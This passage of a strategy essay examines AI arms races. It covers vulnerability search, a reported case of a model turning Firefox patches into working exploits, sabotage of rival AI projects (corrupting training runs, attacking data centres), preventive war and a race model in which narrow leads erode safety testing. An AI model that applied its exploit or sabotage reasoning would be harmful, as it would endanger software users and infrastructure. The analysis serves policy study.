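As search improves, the attacker's average first rises from 9 flaws to 25, then falls almost to zero. But an attacker may need only one flaw, so the defender is fairly safe only once it finds nearly all of them. A state that led in AI hacking might do best to attack early, before its rival's search became that thorough.

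The example leaves out the delay before repairs take effect and the new flaws that developers add. Developers often publish a repair some time before users install it, and in the meantime an attacker can study it to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox web browser, producing working attacks for roughly $1,000 each before users received the update.

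The pattern may also reverse when the attacker is the side that has to cover everything. A state hunting submarines, for example, must search a whole ocean, much as a defender must guard a whole border. If both sides spent enough, the searcher might eventually fill the ocean with sensors and leave submarines nowhere to hide, though its rival would see the sensors being deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is therefore more reassuring about hacking and invasion than about the forces on which nuclear deterrence depends.

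### Countermeasures, sabotage and early war

A rival can defeat a system without having one of its own. In July 1943 British bombers dropped clouds of foil strips to blind German radar during a raid on Hamburg. Britain had delayed using the strips for more than a year because it feared Germany would copy them. German engineers had already tested the same idea and kept it secret for the same reason. The strips greatly reduced British losses at first, but within months German night fighters were getting a new radar that the existing strips did not affect. In March 1944 Britain lost about 95 bombers in a raid on Nuremberg.

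Countermeasures can greatly shorten the window. In the first case above, the leader is ready at month 24 and its rival at month 42. If the rival learns of the system at month 6 and needs a year to make good decoys, it will have them at month 18, six months before the leader can attack. But the rival needs to know what kind of detector it is trying to fool. A decoy that looks convincing to a person might not fool a detector that uses heat or radar, and the rival cannot test its decoys on a program it has never seen. A state that keeps its detector secret may therefore keep its lead longer, although secrecy would also limit realistic training with the detector.

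The rival could also slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating them with AI. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the building. They call the resulting deadlock "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think fear of sabotage could deter a bid for dominance. Each month of delay shortens the window by a month, so sabotage that delayed the leader by 18 months would eliminate the longest window in the first table.

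Sabotage would work better against a superintelligence project than against narrow AI. A huge training run needs a data centre that satellites can see, but a state could train a sonar detector in an ordinary office building and keep copies elsewhere. The satellite factories, launch sites and networks that the whole system needs would be better targets. Even if sabotage succeeded, the damage might not last. The Stuxnet program probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An attack on a satellite factory could also start the war that the saboteur hoped to avoid.

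A rival that expects to lose its ability to resist may decide to fight while it still can. German generals reasoned similarly before 1914. They expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme by 1917 and thought Germany's chances in a war would only get worse. This fear was one of several reasons Germany accepted the risk of war. As Mateusz notes, even a state that thinks it will probably win the race has some incentive to strike first, to remove the remaining chance of losing.

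The main reason to doubt that a rival would start a war early is that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters frightened states as well as ambitious ones. In the early 1960s American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb, but the United States did not attack, and China tested one in 1964. Early war is most likely where the weaker side has no nuclear weapons or believes it is about to lose them. The weaker side cannot know how long it has, and if it overestimates the leader's progress, it may start a war over a system that would never have worked.

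### How close races reduce caution

A state with a short window also has a reason to skip tests. If testing takes up nine of the leader's 24 months of fielding, skipping it can extend an 18-month window to 27 months. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this temptation in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

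Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety is the chance that the team's AI will not cause a disaster if the team wins. But safety takes time, so a team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e measures enmity, from 0 between friends to 1 between bitter enemies, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

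With two teams that know each other's ability, the result takes only a few steps:

1. The leader is ahead in ability by d and chooses safety s.
2. The follower can overtake it only by choosing safety slightly below s − d, which gives the follower a payoff of almost s − d.
3. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e).
4. It will therefore hold back only if s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which means that s is no more than d/e.

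The leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e, where d is its lead and e is the enmity between the teams. Between bitter enemies (e = 1), a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Halving the enmity then lowers it to 80 per cent, and a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's ability. This complicates Turchin's scenario, in which a state has to spy on its rivals to find out whether it is ahead.

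The numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, and any added safety reduces speed. That assumption is only partly right for a targeting system, because testing also makes the system more likely to work. A state that planned to disarm a nuclear rival would have selfish reasons to test its targeting system thoroughly. But if its leaders thought the rival would be ready in three months, they might convince themselves that the remaining tests were unnecessary.

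Executives already argue this way about general-purpose models. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that the size of America's lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China would make almost any lead seem too small.

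ChinaTalk points out that a lead may also shrink more slowly than Amodei's reasoning suggests. In the race model, a follower's ability does not depend on what the leader does. Real followers learn from the leader's published models, so if American companies held new models back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. A leader could then be more cautious than the race model implies. Holding models back would help much less with secret military systems, which rivals cannot learn from in the same way and whose progress they can only guess at.
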